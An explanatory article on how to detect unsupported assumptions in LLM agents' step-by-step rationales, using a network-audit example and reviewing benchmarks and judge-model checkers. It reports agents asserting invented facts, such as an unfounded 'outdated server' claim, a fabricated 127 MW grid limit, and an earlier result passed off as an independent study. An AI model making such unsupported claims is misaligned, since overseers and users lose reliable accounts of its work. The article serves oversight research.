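# Detecting Hallucinated Assumptions in the Rationales of LLM Agents

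## Rationales, observations and unsupported assumptions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug, filling in a web form or checking a computer network for weak points. Before each step, the agent usually writes a few sentences on what it is about to do and why. These sentences, called its *rationale*, are the part of the agent's record that a human supervisor can read most easily.

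A *hallucinated assumption* is a statement about the environment that an agent presents as fact in its rationale without having grounds for it. The term comes from "hallucination", the usual word for fluent but unfounded model output. To detect a hallucinated assumption, a reviewer compares the rationale with what the agent had received up to that point.

### The agent loop

A bare model returns one response to one prompt, whereas an agent works in a loop. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes this loop as observing the current state (such as a tool's output), selecting an action (such as running a scanner), executing it, and reasoning over the result to decide on the next step. An *observation* is whatever the environment returns. ReAct, a widely used agent design, interleaves reasoning, action and observation in this way, so each turn has an observation,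 a rationale, an action and then the next observation. The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of these steps in order.

An agent's observations never show its whole environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models the agent loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The environment has a true state sₜ, which the agent cannot read directly. The agent receives an observation oₜ, a partial view of that state, and maintains a belief state bₜ, its working picture of the environment. It forms a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), from the belief state and the goal g, and uses the plan to choose an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability T(sₜ, aₜ), and the agent updates its belief from what it observes next. T does not include the belief state, so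 an agent that is wrong about a server still acts on the server as it really is.

A rationale describes, or purports to describe, part of the agent's belief state. Whether the stated reason actually produced the action is a separate problem.

### From an open port to an outdated server

In an invented example, a small company has an agent audit the company's network and list the services that need patching. The agent runs Nmap, a common network scanner, against one host and gets back the line "22/tcp open ssh". Here 22 is a port, a numbered endpoint at which a program on the host can accept connections, and SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to a remote machine. The agent then writes, "The SSH server on this host is outdated, so I will schedule an upgrade."

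The sentence is the conclusion of a chain of five inferences, although it sounds like a reading of the line. The scan establishes only the first, that port 22 accepts connections. The scanner tested this and reported the result as "open".

The next inference is that an SSH service answers there. A basic scan takes the word "ssh" in its output from a table, without testing the service. Nmap's *Service and Version Detection* describes a database of about 2,200 well-known services, in which the scanner looks up the name that usually goes with a port number. Nmap's *Well Known Port List* reproduces the row for SSH, "ssh 22/tcp 0.182286", and the scanner prints the first column under SERVICE. (The decimal is how often research scans of the internet found the port open, not the probability that an open port 22 belongs to SSH.) The look-up is usually right, but people run services on unusual ports,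 and Nmap's manual warns that "you should not bet your security on this". The table also holds only one name per port and protocol, though different programs may use the same port. According to Nmap's *Chapter 7. Service and Application Version Detection*, both a firewall's management interface and a Windows chat program use port 258/tcp.

Third, the software has some version, as any server does, but the line does not give it. To learn the version, the agent has to request version detection, which makes the scanner connect to the port and examine the response. According to Nmap's *Technique Described*, most SSH servers identify themselves in a welcome banner, and the scanner compares the banner with about 3,000 stored signatures, some of which extract a version number. Sometimes the match gives the type of service but no version. Nmap's reference guide shows a full result: "22/tcp open ssh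 OpenSSH 5.3p1 Debian 3ubuntu7".

Whether that version is old depends on which versions have come out since. The project behind OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, published *release 10.5* (2026) on 11 August of that year. A language model's training data covers releases only up to a certain date, so an agent that relies on it to judge a version's age may be comparing the server with an outdated list.

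The last inference, from an old version to a vulnerable one, is the least safe of the five, because software distributors *backport* security fixes. They take the fix from the newest version of a program and apply it to the older version they ship. Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* gives an example. Official support for version 5.3 of the programming language PHP ended in August 2014, and in October researchers found a serious flaw in it. PHP's developers fixed the flaw only in later versions. Red Hat added the fix to the 5.3 packages in its Linux distribution, so customers who could not move to PHP 5.4 got a repaired program with the old version number. Customers therefore cannot tell from a package's version number whether it is vulnerable, and scanning tools that rely only on that number produce false positives. According to Canonical's *ubuntu updates releases and repositories explained*,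 security updates for Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, also normally repair the version included in the release without changing the displayed version number.

A recent example is Ubuntu's *USN-8533-1* (2026), a security notice of 13 July that announces OpenSSH fixes for three releases of the system. The repaired packages are 10.2p1-2ubuntu3.4, 9.6p1-3ubuntu13.18 and 8.9p1-3ubuntu0.16. The information about patching is in the suffix, so someone who reads only as far as the hyphen will take the third for a much older and more dangerous program than the first.

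"Outdated" can mean either that newer versions of the software exist or that this copy lacks security fixes. A patching audit checks for missing security fixes, but an agent that writes "outdated" can move from one claim to the other without stating the inference.

### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

The *evidence pool* at a given step is the task text and all observations the agent has received so far. A *claim* is one statement in the rationale that can be true or false on its own. The evidence pool *supports* a claim if it establishes that the claim is true, and *contradicts* a claim if it conflicts with the claim. A claim is *unsupported* if the pool neither supports nor contradicts it.

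The pool excludes the agent's own earlier rationales. If an agent writes "the server is outdated" and relies on that sentence four steps later, having written it doesn't give the agent any more evidence for the claim. The pool also excludes anything the agent observes after writing the rationale. If a later version scan shows that the server was outdated, the claim was true but still unsupported when the agent acted on it.

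It is harder to decide how much general knowledge to allow. Interpreting scanner output requires some, but the pool contains none of what the model learned in training. A workable rule is that general knowledge may connect an observation to a claim (SSH servers normally listen on port 22), while particular facts about this host must come from the pool. Some cases remain borderline. Given the basic scan, a strict reader would call "An SSH server answers on port 22" unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it. Both should accept "An SSH server probably answers on port 22". Reviewers who compare agents need to decide how strict to be before they start labelling.

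The labels change as the pool grows. Suppose the agent next runs a version scan, which returns "OpenSSH 8.9p1 Ubuntu 3ubuntu0.16", and then reads Ubuntu's July notice. On the strict reading, the labels are as follows.

| Claim about the host | After the port scan | After the version scan | After the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port 22 accepts connections | supported | supported | supported |
| An SSH server answers there | unsupported | supported | supported |
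| The server is OpenSSH 8.9p1 | unsupported | supported | supported |
| Newer versions of OpenSSH exist | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| The server lacks the July 2026 fixes | unsupported | unsupported | contradicted |

The two meanings of "outdated" get opposite labels based on the same notice. The notice lists a 10.2p1 package, so newer versions exist, but it also lists the package on this host as repaired.

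An unsupported assumption may still be true. *HalluWorld* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, makes this distinction explicit by separating a reference world from a view. In its terminal tasks, the reference world is the full state of a running Linux filesystem, and the view is the terminal history that the agent could read at that step. Of the 529 test questions for these tasks, 107 target what it calls "uncertainty overclaim", a definite answer where the context is insufficient for one. Another 21 target cases in which a model relies on what it learned in training about a version or an interface instead of the behaviour it has just observed.

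In the audit, a claim can be true and still be unsupported. For example, two hosts both return "22/tcp open ssh", and the agent writes that each server is outdated. Nobody has updated the first host for three years, but the administrator patched everything on the second yesterday. The agent is right about the first and wrong about the second, although it had no grounds for either claim. A reviewer who marks only false claims would pass the first rationale and miss the agent's habit of making unsupported assumptions.

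A supported claim can also be false. Nmap's chapter on version detection mentions administrators who change the version number a vulnerable server displays so that it appears patched. An agent that reads this banner and reports the version it shows makes a supported but false claim. Support depends only on the claim and the record, so a reviewer can check it from the trajectory alone, without access to the server. This is its main practical advantage over checking truth, but a support check does not catch claims based on misleading observations.

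### Hypotheses and assumptions

A good auditing agent has to go beyond its observations, since most of the work is suspecting something and then checking. *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (2025) gives an example of a sound suspicion. If a host has port 3389 open, which is commonly associated with the Windows remote desktop, an attentive human operator would suspect that the host is "probably running Windows". The word "probably" is needed because the open port does not establish which operating system the host runs.

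A *hypothesis* is an unsupported claim that the rationale marks as uncertain and does not treat as established. If the auditing agent had written "the SSH server may be outdated, so I will check its version", its claim would still have been unsupported, but it would have led to a version scan instead of an upgrade that the server may not need or a false entry in the audit report.

The definition depends on both how the agent words a claim and how it acts on it. In "The server may be outdated, so I will record it as a finding", the claim is worded as a hypothesis, but the agent treats it as settled. A reviewer who looked only for words like "may" and "probably" would miss the unsupported assumption.

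Terminology differs between works. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, uses "hallucination" for invented information asserted as truth and puts "guessing without checking" in a separate category, assumption errors. The sentence about the SSH server fits both descriptions, since the agent guessed without checking and then asserted the guess. The assertion is better to look for when reviewing a rationale, because the reviewer can see it in the text but cannot see how the model arrived at it.

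### Kinds of hallucination

Lin and colleagues report that research on language models commonly divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. For example, the claim that SSH servers normally listen on port 80 would be a factuality hallucination, while a summary that lists port 22 as closed when the scan found it open would be a faithfulness hallucination. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) class agents' hallucinations as faithfulness hallucinations because detecting them requires checking the agent against its context.

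*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three parts of the context to which an agent's action can be unfaithful: the task instructions, the history of the interaction and the observations of the environment. An auditing agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it scans an address outside the range that the company authorised. It is unfaithful to the history if it carries on as though a failed scan had succeeded, and to the observations if it misreads the output it receives. Such misreadings also appear in agents' stated reasons. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), an agent defending a simulated network sometimes attributed a message to the wrong fellow agent.

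The SSH assumption fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because it adds a property that the agent's observations neither mention nor contradict, and that the server may have. Classifications by the stage at which the error arises cover it more directly. Lin and colleagues distinguish hallucinations in reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication, and their reasoning type includes plans that seem plausible but are unsupported. The closest match is Qiu and colleagues' "planning hallucination", in which the agent fabricates unsupported premises while planning and then reasons or acts on them. In their perception type, the agent has a tool result on the point but distorts it. The difference between these two types roughly matches the difference between unsupported and contradicted claims.

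Several of these works apply the word "hallucinated" to actions as well as claims, but their definitions of a hallucinated action differ. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An action is wrong if it is incorrect or suboptimal, perhaps because the agent does not know the software or has planned badly, and it is hallucinated if it results from fabricated or misperceived information. For example, an auditing agent that reads every result correctly but scans the hosts in a wasteful order has acted wrongly without hallucinating.

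*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) instead defines an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task. Its example is an action to patch a vulnerability that does not exist. The two approaches agree here, since such a patch wastes time and rests on a fabricated premise. They differ when the agent guesses correctly. If the agent upgrades the SSH server without evidence and the server did need it, the action is not hallucinated under this definition, because it brings the task nearer to completion. In the wasteful order of scanning, any scan that saved no time would count as hallucinated, however accurate the reasons behind it.

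The lucky upgrade is also a problem for the subset view, because it was not a wrong action even though it came from invented information. It seems better to judge separately whether the action helped and whether the agent had grounds for the claims behind it. The progress definition suits a planner that has to choose among candidate actions and can estimate the time each would save. For a reviewer deciding whether to trust an agent's account of a network, the second question matters more, and it has to be answered for each claim.

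## Breaking a rationale into claims and matching them to observations

A three-sentence rationale can contain a correct reading of the tool output, a reasonable inference and an invention, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) addresses the same problem in checking long model-written texts for factual errors. It splits model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and scores them by the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. A reviewer can do the same with a rationale, checking each claim against the agent's evidence pool at that step instead of Wikipedia.

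### The procedure

Let g be the task text, and let oₜ, rₜ and aₜ be the observation, rationale and action at step t. The agent receives oₜ, writes rₜ and then carries out aₜ. A reviewer checks rₜ as follows.

1. Log every step in order, and store oₜ in the form in which the model received it.
2. Build the evidence pool from the task text and the observations up to step t: Eₜ = {g, o₁, …, oₜ}.
3. Split rₜ into claims.
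4. Sort the claims into reports of observations, inferences, background knowledge and predictions.
5. For each claim, look for the passage in Eₜ that bears on it, and note where it is.
6. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. If it is unsupported, note whether the agent marks it as uncertain.

A logging error can undermine every later step. Many logs store an action and its result in one entry. If a reviewer cuts such a log after entry t, the pool of observations will include the result of aₜ, which belongs to oₜ₊₁ and which the agent had not seen when it wrote rₜ. The recorder used for the terminal tests in *HalluWorld* avoids this problem by storing the screen before and after each command separately, along with the command, the working directory, the output and snapshots of the relevant files.

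When splitting a rationale, the reviewer has to word each claim so that it can be understood alone. For example, "it is outdated" becomes "the SSH server on this host is outdated". Words such as "may" and "not" stay with their claim, because dropping either can change the label. A conditional stays whole, since "if the version is below 9.0, the server needs a patch" does not assert that the version is below 9.0. The easiest claims to miss are the ones the agent takes for granted. "I will upgrade the outdated SSH server" states an intention, which is not a claim about the environment, but it presupposes that the host runs an SSH server and that this server is outdated, so the reviewer lists both of these as claims.

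A claim's type determines what counts as support for it. A report, such as "the scan lists port 22 as open", needs one passage with the same content. An inference needs a passage and a rule that leads from the passage to the claim. Background knowledge, such as "SSH servers normally listen on port 22", has no passage in the pool, so reviewers have to decide beforehand whether to accept it from an agreed list or leave it out of the count. Almost every prediction, such as "the upgrade will take a minute", is unsupported when the agent makes it, so it seems best to count predictions separately and compare them with the outcome later. Any claim about the present inside a prediction still gets its label immediately.

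A matching passage has to concern the same host, the same property and the right time. Suppose a scan at step 2 lists port 22 as open, the administrator closes it, and a scan at step 6 lists it as closed. At step 7 the agent writes, "Port 22 is open." A text search would find the line from step 2 and accept the claim, even though the scan at step 6 contradicts it. Of the 529 terminal questions in *HalluWorld*, 187 target this error, in which a model relies on an old value after the terminal has printed a newer one. The pool therefore has to keep its observations in chronological order.

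### Keeping later observations out

A reviewer normally reads a trajectory after the run has ended, which makes it hard to disregard what the agent saw only after making a claim. Knowing the outcome can make a lucky guess look well founded, or a sound inference look careless if something unexpected happened later, so the label would partly measure luck.

Rationales written for training data can also assume facts the agent had not yet observed. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained Llama 3 models to give a reason with each action. Some of their examples recorded only the actions, so they had GPT-4o write the missing reasons. GPT-4o saw the whole record, including what happened after each action, so its prompt included a rule, under the heading "Causal Constraints", to justify each action using only the observations up to that timestep. Without such a rule, GPT-4o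 could write "the mug is in the drawer, so I will open it" for an agent in a household game that had not yet looked in the drawer. A model trained on many such reasons would presumably learn to state facts it had no way of knowing.

In another experiment by Choudhury and Sodhi, a teacher model that could see hidden facts about the game, such as where the necessary objects were, corrected a student model's reasons and actions. The student completed 73.1% of the games when the teacher made minimal use of the hidden facts, 91% when the teacher used them to guide its corrections but avoided revealing them, and 5.22% when the teacher used them excessively. The experiment involved hidden facts rather than future observations, and it measured the student's success rather than whether its reasons were supported. But in both cases the student receives a reason that it could not have arrived at from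 its own record, so the 5.22% result gives an idea of the damage such reasons can do.

Removing later observations is a stronger protection than telling a reader to ignore them. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training tool-using agents and the models that check them, uses both approaches. Its annotators are language models that label each action of a customer-service agent. Some of them see the customer's whole plan and are told to disregard details the customer has not yet mentioned. The annotator that looks for hallucinations does not receive the plan. The equivalent for a network audit is to cut the log at oₜ before anyone starts labelling. A checker that runs live, after the agent proposes an action but before it is executed, cannot be influenced by later observations because oₜ₊₁ does not exist yet.

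### Four claims and the unsupported-claim rate

Suppose the auditing agent has run only the basic port scan, which returned "22/tcp open ssh", and then writes: "Port 22 is open and SSH runs there. The server is outdated and has a known flaw, so I will schedule an upgrade." Removing the intention to schedule an upgrade leaves four claims.

| Claim | Kind | Passage in the pool | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
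| Port 22 is open | report | "22/tcp open" | supported |
| SSH runs there | inference | "ssh" | depends on the inference rule |
| The server is outdated | inference | none | unsupported |
| The server has a known flaw | inference | none | unsupported |

The *unsupported-claim rate* is the fraction of claims that are unsupported. A strict reviewer, who does not accept the service name from a basic scan as evidence, gets 3/4, and a lenient reviewer, who does, gets 2/4. Both judge the same rationale and scan, so the difference of 25 percentage points comes entirely from the reviewers.

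The inference rule therefore has to be written down from the start, for example as "a service name from a scan without version detection does not support the claim that the service is running". If a new kind of case turns up halfway through, the reviewers should extend the rule and relabel the earlier cases it covers. A claim cannot be supported by earlier rationales or by other claims in the same rationale, so the guess in the third claim does not support the fourth.

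The rate leaves out contradicted claims, so it can fall while the agent gets worse. If the agent read Ubuntu's notice and still called the security fixes missing, that claim would move from unsupported to contradicted, and the rate would go down. A report therefore needs to show the share of contradicted claims next to the rate. Hypotheses raise the rate even when the agent goes on to check them, so the report also needs a separate count of the unsupported claims that the agent treats as fact.

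An agent can also lower its rate of unsupported claims by writing more. If it adds six correct readings of other ports to the four claims, the lenient result drops from 2/4 to 2/10, even though the upgrade still depends on the same two guesses. It helps to look separately at the claims the action depends on. The overall rate also depends on how the reviewer combines rationales. If one rationale has 2 unsupported claims out of 4 and another has none out of 16, adding up the claims first gives 2/20, or 10%, while averaging the two rates gives 25%. Either method is defensible if the reviewer uses the same one throughout.

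### Checks that a program can do

Labelling by hand is slow, and a second language model used as a judge makes its own errors. A program can do part of the matching without human labels or a judge model.

The most exact check is a lookup in structured records. A program can turn each scan into records with fields for the host, port, state, service, version and time. The claim "Port 22 is open" can then be checked by looking up the state of that port on the relevant host. The records have to come from the agent's observations, because querying the live server would test whether the claim is true rather than whether the agent's observations support it.

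Looking up a claim requires translating it into a field and a value, and simple programs fail at this translation. "Remote login is exposed" may paraphrase the port claim without sharing any of its keywords, while "Port 22 is not open" contains those keywords but means the opposite. "Outdated" has no corresponding field unless the reviewer adds a table of software releases, which the agent may never have seen.

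Claims of absence are harder still to check. An agent that writes "no other ports are open" makes a claim about every port on the host, and no single line of output can establish it. A missing record may mean that the scanner found the port closed or that it never tried that port. TCP has more than 65,000 port numbers, so a scan of 1,000 leaves most of them untested. The records therefore need to include which ports each scan covered. The program can then accept the claim for those ports and label it unsupported for the rest.

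A checker can also examine the action instead of the text. An agent calls a tool with arguments, such as a host address or an order number, and the checker can require a source for each one. In *CAST*, the Hallucination Checker accepts an argument only if it appears exactly in the earlier conversation, the current observation, the domain rules or the tool descriptions. Common sense and typical defaults do not count as sources, and the checker must flag any value it is unsure about. Saeidi and colleagues used a language model for this check, but a program could do the exact matching.

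Even such a strict rule leaves room for interpretation. In a sample answer from one of the paper's agent prompts, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the agent fills in "San Francisco, CA" as the location and "fahrenheit" as the unit. The user wrote neither string, but exact matching accepts both because they occur in the weather tool's description. It would also accept "celsius", but it would reject "Boston, MA" if the user had written "Boston". A later line in the checker's prompt requires every argument to come from a user message or a tool output, which the sample answer fails to meet. The checker therefore needs a fixed rule for which inferences to allow, as much as a human reviewer does.

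The more serious gap is that the checker examines only tool-call arguments, so a text reply with no tool call passes automatically. In the audit, the agent might call an upgrade tool with the correct host address and the service name "ssh", both copied from the scan. The checker would find a source for each argument but would not examine the assumption that led the agent to call the tool. A call with the wrong host's address, copied from the scan, would also pass.

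Strict checking has a drawback too, because it can flag correct actions. Saeidi and colleagues ran an agent on 500 retail tasks five times each, labelled its actions for hallucination, broken rules and wrong tools, and trained small critic models on the labels. They compared these critics with GPT-4.1, which they only prompted for the role. Correct actions that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged made up 46.8% of all the actions it judged, compared with 13.6% for the critic with 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 passed only 24.0% of all actions as correct, so it must have flagged about two thirds of the correct ones.

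These false alarms hurt the agent's performance. The agent alone averaged 11.5% on a measure of how likely it is to succeed at a task four times out of four. With GPT-4.1 as critic the score fell to 6.0%, and with the small trained critic it rose to 15.9%. These figures cover all three kinds of error together, so they do not measure how well either critic finds hallucinations in particular. A larger trained critic reached 19.5%, but the paper's detailed tables give identical results for it with two different agents, which may be a copying error.

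Numbers are the easiest claims to find in running text. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that uses simulations to assess whether a power grid can take a new connection, such as a solar plant or a data centre. When asked for the maximum load at one point of a standard test grid, the underlying model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts without calling the simulation tool. The simulated limit was 3.9 megawatts.

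Shamseldein responded with three layers of protection. The first is a set of prompt directives that forbid the agent to state a specific value for a grid element unless a simulation in the current conversation produced it or it is a well-known published standard. They also forbid it to present a result from earlier in the same session as an independent "historical study". The agent had done this before, which amounts to counting one observation in the evidence pool twice. The second layer is a fixed classifier that recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the simulation tool, so the language model cannot answer from memory.

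The third layer is a validator that scans the finished answer for text patterns such as a number followed by "MW". It checks the surrounding 150 characters for phrases that explain the number, such as a reference to a published standard. If it finds a number without such a phrase and no suitable simulation tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning. Calls to tools that only list or switch the available software do not count.

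The validator checks whether a tool ran but does not trace the number to the tool's output. An invented value passes if any simulation ran in the same turn, and a correct value from an earlier turn can trigger a warning. Shamseldein acknowledges that conversational phrasing may escape the patterns. An example would be "about thirty times the safe load." The patterns match sentences that deny a value, such as "the limit is not 127 MW," as well as those that assert it. An agent can also invent a claim that contains no number, such as "the study found no violations."

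There is little evidence yet that the second and third layers reduce fabrication. Shamseldein put eight capacity questions to each of two models, with the two layers switched on and then off, and found no invented numbers in either condition. Both models called the simulation tool unprompted every time. The test relied on the validator's own patterns to detect invented numbers, so the result shows only that none of those patterns matched. The layers did measurably reduce the average time per question, from 94 to 28 seconds for DeepSeek-R1, and from 36 to 25 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 on a set with two more questions.

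A stricter version for the audit could easily check whether every number and version string in the rationale appears in the pool. This would catch an invented "OpenSSH 7.4", but not a real version number that the agent attributes to the wrong host. It would also pass the four claims above, whose only number is 22. Argument tracing passes them too, and a lookup has no field for "outdated" or "known flaw". The program should report such claims as unchecked instead of passing them, so that a person or a judge model can review them.

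### Tests in environments with a known state

These checks can find errors in a particular run, but they do not show which kinds of claim models tend to get wrong. *HalluWorld* measures this with closed questions about environments whose true state is recorded, so a program can score the answers without a judge model. Because it tests answers rather than freely written rationales, nobody has to split a text into claims, but the results apply to rationales only indirectly.

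The benchmark has three environments. The first has 839 questions about 33 gridworld levels, which are simple maps with rooms, keys, doors, fire and floods. The second has 350 questions about chess positions from real puzzles. The software alters these positions with random legal moves (14 by default) so that a model cannot rely on memorized positions. The third uses 132 recordings of an agent working on 110 software tasks in a Linux terminal. The researchers used a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, as the agent because they wanted recordings with many mistakes.

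The questions fall into five kinds. Perceptual questions are about a value directly visible in the current observation, and memory questions are about something the model has to track across several earlier observations. Causal questions are about why something happened or what an action would lead to. Uncertainty questions test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence, and compound questions require it to combine several parts of the record. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the board shows the whole position.

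The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three of the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with extended reasoning on, and GPT-4o has no such mode.

| Environment | Model | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Gridworld | Opus 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
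| Gridworld | GPT-4o | 12.6 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Chess | Opus 4.6 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Chess | GPT-4o | 62.9 | 51.3 | 91.7 | 53.0 | – | 90.0 |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal | Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |
| Terminal | GPT-4o | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 39.6 |

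The terminal results are the most relevant to a network audit. GPT-5.5 almost always read a value correctly from a record tens of thousands of characters long, but it got nearly a quarter of the uncertainty questions wrong. In the gridworlds, the same model almost never got uncertainty questions wrong and made the most errors when predicting the effects of actions. Good performance on uncertainty in a tidy test environment is therefore weak evidence that a model will report that something is unknown when it reads real tool output. In the terminal, the error rate on uncertainty questions also rose with the number of commands in the record, while the rates for most other kinds of question stayed level or rose slightly.

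*HalluWorld* interprets the terminal figure as a failure to answer "cannot determine", but that may be only part of the explanation. In one of its two printed examples of a terminal uncertainty question, a script loads a dataset only to count the entries and then saves a model file, with no training in between. The question is whether the saved file contains updates from training on that data, and the correct answer is "contradicted". The other example has the same answer. So the category seems to mix unsupported claims with contradicted ones, and the figure does not separate them.

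The reference answers for the terminal environment are also less certain than those for chess and the gridworlds, which software computes from the state of the game. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the terminal questions and their answers from the recordings, and rated how answerable and difficult the questions were. Comparisons between models need care because models with extended reasoning could produce up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 256.

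Some of the gridworlds contain written notices that are out of date or false, and models often relied on them over what they could observe directly. In one level, even a true notice raised the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning from 28.4% to 42.0%, though it lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 18.8% to 13.7%. In chess, a false text description of the position next to the correct board raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. An auditing agent faces the same kind of conflict when a welcome banner gives a different version number from the installed package.

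An agent writes its rationales during a task, but most of these questions were asked outside one. In another gridworld experiment, models answered questions while moving through a map, then answered questions about the same path without having to move. Five of twelve models made significantly fewer errors while moving, and none made significantly more. GPT-5.5 showed the largest improvement, with an error rate of 27.4% while moving and 40.7% otherwise. Another model had always chosen the route, so the experiment shows the effect of following a task, not of making one's own decisions.

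More reasoning effort helped in some environments and not in others. In chess, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's rate of wrong answers from 48.3% to 0.3%. In the gridworlds, the model's overall rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse in the gridworlds, going from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, mainly because its error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. *HalluWorld* suggests, but does not test, that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate states.

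In the terminal environment, more reasoning effort reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate from 20.8% to 13.8%. Its error rate on uncertainty questions fell from 41.3% to 35.6% with a little reasoning, but more reasoning didn't reduce it further. GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions was 19.2% without reasoning, 22.1% at the low setting, 23.1% at medium, 15.7% at high and 21.4% at the highest. The benchmark's explanation is that reasoning interferes with a model's ability to abstain, but the data is weak evidence for this because there are only about a hundred uncertainty questions, so the rise from 19.2% to 23.1% amounts to about four answers.

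## Using a second model to judge whether a rationale is supported

Program checks do not settle the most important claims in the audit, such as "the server is outdated". Checking these claims requires working out what each sentence asserts and deciding whether the scan establishes it. A *judge model* is a second language model that does this, which makes it practical to check thousands of steps.

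Even when an action looks easy to check, judging it can require reading the agent's rationale. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a web agent had to sort a catalogue by a field called "Heavy shoulder", which did not exist. The agent issued the command click('a265') and wrote that it assumed a265 was that field's identifier. A program can check whether the page contains element a265, but finding out that the agent took it for the missing field requires reading the agent's text.

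### What the judge receives and returns

For each step, the judge needs the task text, the earlier actions and observations, the current observation, the rationale, the action and a *rubric*, a written set of rules for assigning labels. The rubric should state that earlier rationales do not count as evidence. If the reviewer has already split the rationale into claims, the judge can return one label per claim, with the passage it relied on and a short reason. A fixed output format lets a program read the result.

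Published judges see very different amounts of the agent's trajectory. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of legal agents, the judge reads all of it, including tool outputs and the agent's memory. It answers yes or no to each item on a checklist and marks the text responsible for any violation. The benchmark distinguishes 27 kinds of hallucination and splits them among seven prompts, so that each call covers one family of errors.

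The judge prompt in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial systems, has slots for the question, a characteristic answer, the agent's thinking and its final response. It has no slot for tool output, so the judge sees a tool's result only if the agent's text includes it. An auditing agent could therefore misreport a scan, and the judge would have no scan output to check the report against. The prompt does include a useful list of behaviors that do not count as hallucinations, such as choosing a suboptimal tool or correctly reporting a limitation.

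The rubric must also make clear that the judge is assessing support, not truth. Qiu and colleagues give their judges the whole conversation and the tool definitions, and ask for the exact wrong words, the turn they appear in, a correction and a reason. The judge may also answer "uncertain". In one worked example from their prompt, an assistant looks up a research paper. The tool finds no such paper, yet the assistant names the conference that published it and the professor behind it. The prompt gives "uncertain" as the correct answer. That is defensible if the question is whether the paper exists, since a failed search does not prove that it doesn't. In a support check, however, the assistant's claims are clearly unsupported, because nothing in the record establishes the conference or the professor.

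### Frozen decision points

An agent's run rarely goes the same way twice, which makes it hard to test several models on the same mistake. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang et al., July 2025) addresses this by saving an agent's complete input at a chosen step as a *snapshot*. Zhang and colleagues searched existing agent benchmarks for situations in which agents tend to invent things, adapted tasks to produce those situations, and let agents work on them for tens of steps. They took snapshots at steps where the record already contained enough evidence for a correct decision. They then used a language model, o4-mini, to produce variants, for example by rewriting a simulated colleague's question.

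Every model under test receives the same snapshot and writes one rationale and one action, so the evidence pool is the same for all of them. The drawback is that an agent that tries to look for more information cannot obtain it.

The benchmark has six risk settings, one of which comes in two versions. The rates in the table are the lowest and highest among 11 models. They exclude two DeepSeek models because some snapshots were too long for them to process.

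| Risk setting | Situation at the frozen step | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent has no information about | 32.3–49.6 |
| Unexpected transition | The agent's last action changed nothing | 20.5–56.4 |
| Unachievable goal | The task refers to something that does not exist | 41.2–65.0 |
| Ill-specified instructions | The task contains a plausible but wrong explanation of a software bug | 20.3–49.3 |
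| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating an action that does not work | 22.7–59.1 |
| Flawed history, erroneous | Test output shows that the agent's repair failed | 18.5–40.4 |
| Pop-up distraction | An advertisement or notice appears on the page | 0–15.0 |

The judge, also o4-mini, scores each response 2 for faithful, 1 for incomplete or 0 for hallucinated. When a field is missing, an agent gets 2 for reporting the problem, 1 for continuing to scroll to look for it, and 0 for acting as if the field were there. In the unexpected-transition setting, an agent that sensibly repeats the failed action without mentioning the failure gets only 1, so the score depends on the rationale as well as the action.

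Let C be the set of snapshots and u(c) the score on snapshot c. The utility score US is the average score, and the hallucination rate HR is the share of snapshots with a score of zero:

US = (1/|C|) Σ u(c)

HR = (1/|C|) Σ 1[u(c) = 0]

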